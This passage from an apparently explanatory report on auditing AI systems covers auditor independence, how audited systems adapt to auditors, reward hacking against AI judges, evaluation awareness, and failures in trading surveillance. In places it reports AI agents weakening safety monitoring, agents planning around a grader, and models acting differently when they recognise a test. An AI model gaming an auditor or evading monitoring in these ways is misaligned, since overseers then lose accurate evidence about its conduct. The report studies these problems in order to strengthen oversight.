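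Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator or an independent body could pay the auditors from it. Random assignment is harder for human auditors because few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and some of those already have ties to its developer. It is much easier for auditor models, because a regulator could take a list of approved models, exclude any from the audited developer, and draw one at random from the rest.

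Back-checking is easier in AI than it was in Gujarat in one respect: a log stays the same, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, so a second auditor can examine exactly the evidence the first one saw. Deciding which auditor is right is harder, because a rule such as "do not mislead the user" leaves more room for disagreement than a numerical pollution limit, and a second auditor model may share the first one's mistakes. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. And the plants cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish them, whereas an AI auditor's report may have no such power behind it.

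The way auditors are paid matters as well as who pays them. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) used a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies to compare ways a government could reward auditors. In the model, good auditing costs more than poor auditing. The government cannot tell the two apart directly, but companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to take risks.

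In the model, paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour defeats itself. If good auditors deter companies from taking risks, there is little left to catch. The auditors' income falls while their costs stay the same, so they stop investing in better methods, and companies can take risks again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors every time, except when evidence shows that they missed something they should have found. The government then needs a way to discover misses, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. The recommendation comes from a model, not an experiment, and it would have a drawback where risks are low, because good auditors would also slow down harmless work.

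### The White House commitments

American policy has so far left the choice of auditor to the companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

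Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an agreement to hire outside auditors by 31 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due.

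An outside auditor is better than none. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings of factory pollution in Gujarat. Public attention may make these auditors more careful than the ones in Gujarat. The accord would offer better protection if companies also had to disclose what they pay their auditors, publish the terms of the audit and explain any change of auditor.

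### Proposals for independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules of this kind. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American public companies.

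Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that would show how much an audit can establish. At the first level, which is the best that auditors currently achieve, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level involves more private information and an examination of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

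Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would probably gain from a larger market for audits. Still, the experience in Gujarat supports the contributors' concern about how auditors are paid.

Under the proposal, an AI system could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly with the auditor. This could bring back the problem it is meant to solve if the developer supplies the system, because the auditor would then see the evidence only through the developer's own model. The auditor would need to choose the model, or at least compare a random sample of its summaries with the originals under supervision.

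### Regulators that depend on developers' products

A regulator can also come to depend on a developer as its customer. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, an AI assistant that helps its staff review clinical trial plans and identify which sites to inspect first. Press reports said Elsa was built on Anthropic's Claude. The FDA also decides whether medical devices that contain AI can go on sale. If a manufacturer built such a device on Claude, the agency would be using a model to help review a product that contains the same model or a closely related one.

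That would not by itself make the review unfair, since staff remain responsible for decisions. But an agency that relies on one supplier for its daily work has something to lose from a dispute with it. Low prices can encourage such reliance. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, so an agency could easily build procedures around a product before knowing its full cost.

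Governments can also end an agency's access to a model. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and a court temporarily blocked the order the next month. The dispute was unrelated to the quality of Claude's work for the agencies. An agency that uses a commercial model for enforcement needs a tested replacement in case the developer or the government ends the contract.

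The conflict of interest would be greater if an agency that supervises general-purpose AI models used one of them to check the others. In the closest case so far, METR, an outside investigator rather than a regulator, used an OpenAI model and free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents.

### What independence costs in access

Developers have a serious argument for auditing their own models. They know how they trained a model and which faults they have already seen. They can read its internal activity, while an outsider may see only the text it produces. They can also stop an agent mid-task, which a visiting auditor cannot do. An independent auditor with limited, late access might therefore catch less than one with full access and a conflict of interest.

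The Hugging Face breach shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), OpenAI has since tested its current monitoring of models' written reasoning on the records, and reports that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. No outside auditor could have done that. But although OpenAI was in the best position to act, it was not running the monitoring during those evaluations. Weeks earlier, its security staff had noticed the agents' message board and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

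A sensible division of labour is for developers to run real-time monitors and for outsiders to examine how well those monitors work and what the developer does with the alerts. Outsiders need access to do this, and where access is voluntary, a developer has less reason to grant it if it cannot influence the audit's scope, auditor or publication. METR's worry about future invitations is an example of the resulting pressure on auditors, and Singh concludes that evaluators' access needs protection when their findings are unwelcome.

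Singh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, and that OpenAI supports mandatory independent verification under a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act. A legal right of access would let auditors publish harsh findings without risking the next audit. That right would also have to work in practice, since even the EU AI Office has had trouble getting access to some models. Where access is still voluntary, auditors can at least publish the limits the developer set, as METR did, so that readers know what the auditors weren't allowed to investigate.

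## How systems adapt to an auditor they know

Even an accurate, independent auditor can become ineffective once the systems it checks, or the people who build them, learn how it works. Adaptation is a change in behaviour that improves the auditor's verdict without improving compliance, such as a driver slowing down only near speed cameras.

### The inspection game

The inspection game is a simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. A violator gains g by breaking a rule. An inspector audits with probability q, an audit catches the violation with probability d, and the fine is F. The expected fine is the product of the last three, so complying pays when

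q·d·F > g

Suppose the gain from a violation is 10, the inspector audits 20% of cases, an audit catches 90% of violations and the fine is 100. The expected fine is 18, so complying pays. If the violator can spend 2 on adaptation that cuts the share of violations an audit catches from 90% to 30%, the expected fine falls to 6 and the total cost of violating to 8. Violating now pays, although the audit rate and the fine haven't changed. To make compliance pay again, the inspector would have to audit more than 27% of cases, raise the fine above 133, or catch more than 40% of the adapted violations it audits.

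An AI model has no money to lose, so for a model in training, F can stand for the reward it loses when the auditor flags it. For a company, F can include more than the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether companies remove people's data from their AI models. It counts both the fine and the usefulness the AI model loses when the company has to remove the data properly.

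Repeated audits can make up for a low chance of detection, but they help less if the company has adapted to the auditor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 data-protection controls. An auditor who inspects 8 of them, and finds 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and, if the audits are independent, a 69% chance over three annual audits. If the company has adapted to the auditor, a fault missed in one audit will probably be missed in the next, so the chance over three audits is lower than 69%.

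Heavier fines may also reduce violations less than expected. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to AI oversight, discusses this "paradox of penalties". When audits take effort, a heavier fine lets the inspector do fewer of them. Without adaptation, the inspector in the example has to audit about 11% of cases to deter violations with a fine of 100, but under 6% with a fine of 200. The violation rate then depends on the inspector's effort and rewards. If an audit takes effort worth 1 to the inspector and a catch is worth 20, auditing is worthwhile only when at least 5.6% of cases are violations, so violations settle at about that rate whatever the fine. If adaptation cuts d, the chance that an audit catches a violation, to 0.3, they settle at about 17%.

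Researchers have disputed how well the paradox holds in repeated games or with more players. It disappears if the inspector can commit to a fixed audit rate, which is easier with an AI auditor because each extra audit costs little. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several settings, but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work. Noisy or partial verification is the harder problem here, because systems adapt by making audits less reliable.

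### Real improvement and gaming

In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues coined the term "strategic classification" for the problem of sorting people who know the sorting rule and can change how they appear. In one of their examples, a school selects children by the number of books in their homes because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

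If owning 100 books used to indicate a suitable home and parents will buy up to 40 more to get a place, the school can anticipate this by requiring 140. But a family that owns and has read 110 books must then buy another 30. A stricter threshold therefore makes gaming harder but also burdens some people who already qualified.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) notes that research of this kind usually considers one classifier and one response to it. But a regulated AI system faces audits over many reporting periods, and its operator can choose when and how far to drift out of compliance. The benchmark therefore measures how long different audit schedules take to detect the drift.

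The number of books stops predicting success once it becomes a target, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Similarly, traders can disguise spoofing (placing orders they mean to cancel), and taxpayers can fit their returns to published software.

An auditor is often meant to change the behaviour of the systems it checks. Suppose an auditor flags agents that delete customers' files without approval. If the developer trains its agents to ask first, the auditor flags them less often and the files are safer. If the agents only learn to describe deletions in words that the auditor is less likely to flag, it also flags them less often, but the files are in as much danger as before. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that doesn't come from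 the auditor, such as customers' reports of missing files.

### Why AI systems adapt more easily

A company can learn what a human inspector overlooks only slowly and at some risk, because any attempt could end in a fine. A developer with a copy of an auditor model can run it on thousands of outputs in an afternoon without risking a sanction. In the inspection game, this would lower the cost of adaptation from 2 to almost zero.

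Gaming can also happen without anyone intending it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) points out that developers choose prompts, agents and models by their scores from an automated evaluator. If a developer tries 100 versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may comply better than the others, or it may commit violations that the auditor misses. Choosing by flag count favors both kinds of version, and the developer doesn't know which kind it has released.

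Training can teach a system to exploit an auditor, because it reinforces whatever the auditor scores highly. In an experiment in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated search for better agents found that an AI judge was sensitive to certain words. Nothing in the search had pointed to this weakness, but imitating those words was an easier way to get a high score than doing more precise work.

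The judge itself had a similar problem. Tuning a judge on 10 cases made it fit those cases rather than human judgement in general. Rewriting a judge's instructions did not solve such problems. The changes that worked restricted what the judge could do, for example by making it write its reasons before giving a score.

A system can even adapt to an auditor that isn't there. In the Hugging Face breach, agents planned around a grader that was not in use. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

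### Scores that rise faster than quality

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a system is optimised heavily against a fixed evaluator. They optimised language models to get high scores from a reward model (a model that rates answers) and used a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. As optimisation continued, scores from the smaller reward model kept rising, but scores from the larger one rose at first and then fell.

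*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* cites a similar result by Zhou, in which a judge passed more and more answers while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The paper also tests a defence in which the judge commits to its own answer before it sees the one it is judging. On a task the judge could not solve, the defence made the results worse in both runs. In one run, the optimised answers were correct exactly as often as the judge's own.

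Picking the highest-scoring of several answers is enough to make its score overstate its quality. Suppose 32 answers are equally good, and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top answer will look about 2 points better than it is. With 1,000 answers, it will look about 3.2 points better.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this effect for panels of judges. Leaving aside any constant bias in the scores, they prove that the expected overstatement is at most

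√(2v·ln K)

where K is the number of answers and v reflects the variance of the panel's average error. A panel helps by reducing v. Nine judges with independent errors would cut the 2 points in the example to about 0.7, but with an error correlation of 0.4 they would cut it only to 1.4. No number of judges with that correlation could bring it below about 1.3.

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and every possible combination of five scoring models selected one. On the 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score from all five was correct 10% of the time. A random choice would have been correct about 3% of the time, while a perfect selector would have reached about 37%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The panel of five chose correct answers about 3 percentage points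 more often than a single scoring model and overstated the quality of its choices less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat a simple average. The test covered one task and used a weak model to write the answers, so the percentages provide little evidence about current auditors.

Comparing judges' scores can't reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge gives long answers an extra half point, the scores look the same as they would if long answers deserved it. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish these cases from the scores alone. Since optimisation can find such shared errors, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge also fools the others.

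An auditor's average accuracy can also hide the problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used 5,000 prompts with four answers each. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, the judge's overall correlation with the correct labels greatly overstated how well it chose between answers to the same prompt, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Similarly, an auditor could recognise well which tasks tend to produce violations but be poor at telling which of two versions of an agent complies better.

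### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory test followed a fixed, published procedure so that carmakers could design their engines to meet the standard and regulators could compare one car with another. But this also made the test easy to recognise. Repeating it would have helped little, because the chance of detection was close to zero each time.

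Road tests exposed the cars. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and found emissions far above the limit. The European Union has since added road tests to the laboratory tests it requires for new models. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, which suggests that a very large penalty may not deter a company that expects to escape detection.

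### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately designed to do so. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the most advanced models do much better than chance when asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger openly available models are better at recognising tests. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

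System cards, the documents AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, can report whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (*System Card*). The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that this model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the rise more to an increase in refusals and to their wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Counting comments also misses any recognition that a model does not put into words. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and studies the effects of suppressing those signs.

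Comparing models' ability to spot tests is difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. They found that the choice of model to produce the examples of real use accounted for about 11% of the variation in results and could change which model ranked highest. A question that measured one model's awareness well could give results near chance for another. A model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while doing the task.

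It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models. In a third study, the effect varied in both size and direction between models.

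Even a moderate effect could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it classifies the task as a test and in 4% of runs when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the auditor will measure a violation rate of 1.6%, but the rate in real use will be 3.7%.

Auditing logs of real work avoids much of this problem, as road tests did for cars. A model may still learn that its real work is monitored, but if monitoring covers all of that work, the model has no unmonitored work to treat differently.

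### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank regulators have argued for years about how much an audited party should know about the audit. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs a yearly stress test of the largest banks, using its own models to project each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Fed used to describe its models without fully revealing them.

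Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's governing board, opposes full disclosure. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s by buying cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. These "macro hedges" reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become far too expensive to maintain in a real downturn. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks had adapted to the test despite secrecy about the models.

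In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr expects disclosure of the Fed's models to make its test easier to game, because banks could buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. He adds that banks would object only to the parts of the models that demand too much capital, so revisions would tend to weaken the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and all come to depend on the Fed's, which Barr calls a "model monoculture". The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

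Secrecy also has drawbacks. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that it prevents outsiders from checking the models' accuracy, and that inaccurate models can lead banks to use their resources badly. Supporters of disclosure at the Fed also pointed to the lack of an appeals process, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Banks' trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for comment.

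*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) mathematically analyses whether a regulator should keep its model secret. A bank knows how a risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator's model gives only an imprecise estimate. The bank sometimes wants to buy the asset even when this would be bad for society. If it can see that the model will pass the asset, it buys regardless of what it knows. If the model is secret, the risk of failing makes the bank more careful, but it may then avoid assets that would be good for society.

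Suppose a cautious bank gains 10 from buying an asset that passes and loses 30 if the asset fails. It will buy only if the chance of passing is above 75%. It buys nothing if the test is secret and passes 70% of good assets and 30% of bad ones. If the regulator makes the test easier, so that 80% of good assets and 40% of bad ones pass, the bank buys only the good assets. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely.

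Full disclosure is better than secrecy if banks differ enough and one pass mark has to apply to all. A reckless bank that loses only 5 from failing will buy any asset with more than a 33% chance of passing. It would avoid bad assets under the harder test but buy them under the easier one, so neither test works well for both banks. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a plain-language account by the same researchers, adds that partial disclosure with a hard test works best when failing costs banks little.

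The Fed chose more disclosure when its board voted 6 to 1 on 30 September 2026 to finalise the reforms, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only vote against. The Fed will invite public comment each year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. Bao (鲍), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level.

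Disclosure had already slowed the stress-testing process. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing stress-related requirements until 2027 so that the next ones could reflect public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. It is not yet known whether banks will game the published models more.

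A staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed testing banks' finances as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December, to leave time for public comment. This part of the reform could also limit gaming, because if the Fed publishes its scenarios after 30 September, banks can no longer rearrange the finances it will test that year. An AI auditor could similarly collect agents' logs before announcing exactly how it will examine them.

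### Secrecy, random audits, rotation and published rules

Secrecy about an auditor is most useful when the auditor relies on imperfect signs of a violation that are easy to imitate. Hiding its instructions is not enough if it is built on a commercial model, because anyone can rent and study similar models. Every verdict also reveals a little about how the auditor works. The best protection is to have at least one auditor that is never used to train a system or choose between its versions, so that nothing has been optimised against that auditor.

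But a developer that does not know why an auditor flagged its agent may be unable to fix the fault or contest a false alarm. Like the cautious bank, the developer may also play safe by making the agent refuse useful work. Leitner and Williams's result favours secrecy only if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely, but an AI law usually applies one standard to very different companies.

Random audits are useful when each audit is accurate but expensive. In the original example, auditing 20% of cases was enough because the violator could not tell which cases would be audited. Randomness does little against adaptation that makes violations hard to spot even when audited. An AI auditor can read every case, which would raise the expected fine for an adapted violation from 6 to 30. Violating would then pay only if adaptation cut d below 0.08. Reading every case also produces many more false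 alarms, so random selection may be more useful for choosing which cases a person checks further.

When penalties are weak, announcing which cases will be audited can work better than auditing at random. Leitner and Williams (2020), in a draft, cite a result of this kind by the economist Edward Lazear. If the fine in the example were 30, random audits of 20% of cases would give an expected fine of 5.4 and deter nobody. If the inspector instead announced that it would audit one particular fifth of the cases, the expected fine there would be 27, which would deter violations in those cases.

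Rotating auditors makes adaptation less worthwhile if the auditors have different weaknesses. Suppose an inspector alternates at random between the auditor that catches 30% of adapted violations and another that catches 80% of them. The average is 55%, so violating costs 13 in total and is no longer worthwhile. If the second auditor shares most of the first one's weaknesses and catches only 40%, the average is 35%, so violating costs 9 and is still worthwhile. Rotation therefore depends on a low correlation between the auditors' errors, which using models from different developers does not guarantee. Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time.

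Publishing a rule works best when the rule is easy to check directly and hard to satisfy without complying. An example is a ban on deleting a database without an approval recorded in a system that the agent can't edit. An agent that adapts its behaviour to satisfy that rule is complying with it. Publication is riskier for a rule such as "do not mislead the user" if the auditor judges compliance from the style of the agent's answers.

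A regulator can publish a rule while keeping the auditor private. It can also explain each finding to the developer concerned, though each explanation reveals a little about the auditor.

Barr's objection that published models cannot be made secret again matters less for auditor models, which are likely to be replaced often. A regulator could keep the current auditor secret and release it to outside researchers after retiring it, so they can check its past verdicts. This would reveal little about the next auditor unless the two had the same weaknesses, as successive models from one developer might.

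## Automated surveillance of securities trading

Securities markets are the closest precedent for using AI systems to police other AI systems. Algorithms place most of the orders on large stock and futures exchanges, and other algorithms search those orders for signs of manipulation. Traders have had years to adapt to this surveillance. Few of the algorithms on either side have been language models, so the precedent is more informative about the enforcement chain around an auditor than about how well an auditor model judges.

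Spoofing is the clearest example of what these systems look for. A trader spoofs by placing orders they intend to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand.

### One spoofed order, from record to case

Suppose the highest price any buyer will pay for a futures contract is $100.00 and the lowest price any seller will accept is $100.02. A trader with 10 contracts to sell offers them at $100.03, then places orders to buy 500 contracts at $99.99. Other traders' algorithms treat the large orders as a sign of demand and raise their own bids, and one of them buys the 10 contracts at $100.03. Half a second later, the trader cancels all the buy orders. The trader has earned three cents more per contract than an immediate sale would have brought, and the buyer has paid a higher price because of demand that did not exist.

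The exchange logs each order, change, cancellation and trade, with the time, price, quantity and responsible firm. For US stocks and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail combines such records from exchanges and brokers, so investigators can follow an order from firm to firm and link it to a customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the audit trail's creation after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and investigators took months to reconstruct the trading. The audit trail does not cover futures, so it would not contain the orders in this example.

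A surveillance system then tests the records against a rule. A simple rule might raise an alert if a trader's orders on one side of the market are at least ten times as large as those on the other, the small order is filled, and the trader cancels at least 90% of the large ones within two seconds. The example meets all three conditions. A shorter time limit would miss slower spoofers, while looser conditions would flag many market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and constantly cancel orders as prices move. Some systems add models trained on cases that analysts have already judged. These models can find patterns that no rule covers, but they can also learn to miss the kinds of cases that the analysts missed.

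An analyst reads the alert, then checks whether news explains the cancellation and how often the trader has done the same thing. If the pattern still looks suspicious, a British firm must send a report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator. In the United States, an exchange or FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, can discipline its own members or refer the matter to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Investigators can then demand messages and testimony. The case may end in a settlement or go to trial and appeal.

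People could not do the first part of this work by hand. The FCA receives 400 million order book messages and 53 million derivatives reports a day, according to *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), a speech by its director of market oversight. It also receives more than 8 billion transaction reports a year. A person reading one order message per second for eight hours could read 28,800, so reading a single day's messages would take about 14,000 people. The Consolidated Audit Trail takes in hundreds of billions of records a day.

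Figures on how many alerts lead to cases are much harder to find than figures on data volume. Holland did not say how many alerts the FCA's data produce or how many lead to a case. Even a published ratio would be hard to interpret. One case per thousand alerts could mean that the rule raises too many false alarms, which is likely when violations are rare, or that investigators lack the time or evidence to pursue valid alerts.

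### Manipulation across venues and products

Spoofing is harder to detect if the misleading orders and the profitable trade are in different markets. A share may trade on a dozen exchanges, and its price also affects options, futures and funds that contain it. A trader could place misleading orders in one market and profit in another. One exchange would then see only a large cancelled order with no matching trade, and the other only an ordinary trade.

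Detecting abuse across instruments and venues requires combining the records, matching the trader's accounts and knowing which products move together. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 190 with 20 related products to 19,900 with 200. At a fixed false-alarm rate per pair, that increase would produce about a hundred times as many false alarms. Haque (2026) reports in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that AI could help to track such abuse. It could plausibly learn which combinations matter, but a model cannot connect two parts of a pattern if it receives data on only one of them.

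### JPMorgan's missing orders

In June 2021, while connecting its systems to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance had not been receiving all of its order data. The gaps affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide, and some went back to 2014 or earlier, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024). On one unnamed US exchange, the bank failed to check more than 99% of order messages from 2014 to 2021, which amounted to billions of messages.

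The bank had not configured some of its data feeds properly. Its quarterly check compared some of the data its surveillance systems received with what they should have received, but left out data that came directly from exchanges. The bank assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchange's records may well have been accurate, but that did not ensure that the surveillance systems received them.

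JPMorgan told the CFTC that most of the missing activity on that exchange came from three large algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets clients trade on an exchange through a bank's membership. A surveillance programme meant to monitor algorithmic trading had therefore missed trades by some of the heaviest algorithmic traders.

In September 2020, JPMorgan settled charges that it had engaged in spoofing and manipulation between 2008 and 2016. As part of the settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of alert to detect spoofing. JPMorgan later said that it had not known at the time about the gaps in its surveillance. Neither number could have revealed them, because neither measures what share of the orders on each exchange reaches the system.

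Three regulators penalised the bank in 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $250 million penalty in *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*, and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the parent company about $98.2 million. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million of what the bank paid the other two, so the total was about $448 million. JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings, but it admitted to the CFTC how large the gaps were and what had caused them.

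The OCC (2024) also required JPMorgan to ask whether the regulator objected before adding any new trading venue. JPMorgan said it had closed the gaps by 2023, and the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*. The CFTC's order does not identify any manipulation in the missing data, but it required JPMorgan to go back and check for it.

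### Alerts that could not fire

JPMorgan's failure was unusual mainly for its size. The FCA newsletter *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three British cases without naming the companies.

Firm A bought a system to detect insider dealing, which is trading on important information before it becomes public. The system raised an alert only if a suspicious trade coincided with both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the system raised no insider dealing alerts for more than three years. Firm A found out when the FCA asked about potentially suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

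Firm B wrote its own model to flag corporate bond trades that were soon followed by a sharp move in the bond's price. Because of a coding mistake, the model flagged a trade only if the firm also traded that bond on the day of the price move. This made no difference for bonds that trade every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, the model did not flag the purchase unless the firm traded the bond again on Wednesday. The mistake lasted for several years, until the firm's trading staff reported a suspicious case and the compliance team found there had been no alert.

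Firm C, like JPMorgan, was missing data from clients with direct connections to an exchange. Its other orders still produced alerts, which may have reassured staff that everything was working.

Firm B's model produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the FCA. Its precision may have looked excellent even though it missed suspicious trades in rarely traded bonds.

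Routine testing may not find such faults either. In 2023 the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested the models they use to detect front running, or trading ahead of a client's order. Most ran some kind of test every year, but about half concentrated on calibration, checking whether thresholds were set at the right levels. Calibration would not have helped Firm A, because adjusting the threshold for price moves cannot make up for a missing news feed.

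### Why silence looks like compliance

If an alert never fires, the record looks the same whether nobody broke the rule or the alert is broken. The compliance officer has no case to investigate, and the officer's manager sees a low number of suspected violations. A false alarm gives people a reason to complain because it wastes their time, but a broken alert saves them time and gives them no such reason.

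How suspicious silence should be depends on how often a working alert would fire. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of none in t years is

P(no alerts) = e^(−λt)

If an alert normally fires once a month, six months without an alert would happen by chance only about 0.25% of the time, so somebody should check the system. If it normally fires once a year, a year without an alert has a 37% chance, and even three years without one have a 5% chance. A lack of alerts is therefore least informative for rare violations, which are often the most serious. A new system also has no history from which to estimate how often an alert should normally fire.

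Partial failures are harder to notice. If a working model would raise 100 alerts a year and a faulty version raises 70, both numbers look plausible to someone who does not know the right one. Firm A's failure might have lasted longer if its rule had required either a price move or a news story, rather than both, because price moves alone would have kept triggering some alerts.

Where the documents explain how a failure was discovered, the discovery began with a new exchange that needed connecting, a regulator's question or a trader speaking up, rather than with an alert. Firms can look for silent failures by comparing the number of orders sent with the number received, or by planting known violations to see whether an alert fires.

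### Dependence on a few vendors

Many firms buy their surveillance systems from the same suppliers. JPMorgan used SMARTS, which belongs to the exchange operator Nasdaq. Nasdaq has said that about 50 marketplaces and 20 regulators use its surveillance technology. Banks and brokers use a version for firms. An exchange, its members and its regulator may therefore all rely on the same company's software.

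A fault in a shared product could stop alerts at many firms at once, and a trader who learned its standard thresholds could exploit them across firms. The cases above do not show either problem. JPMorgan failed to configure its feeds, Firm A never checked that the news was arriving, and Firm B had written its own model. The FCA has seen failures in both bought and in-house systems. A vendor could help find silent failures by comparing alerts across its customers. Three years without an insider dealing alert would stand out if similar firms received several a month.

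Firms remain responsible for the systems they buy. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, Johnson (2024) wrote of the JPMorgan case that relying on outside providers "offers no defense to regulatory violations". She added that even carefully designed compliance programmes that use AI may fail, and that firms may need backup measures because of their assumptions about a supplier's product.

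### Proving what an algorithm meant

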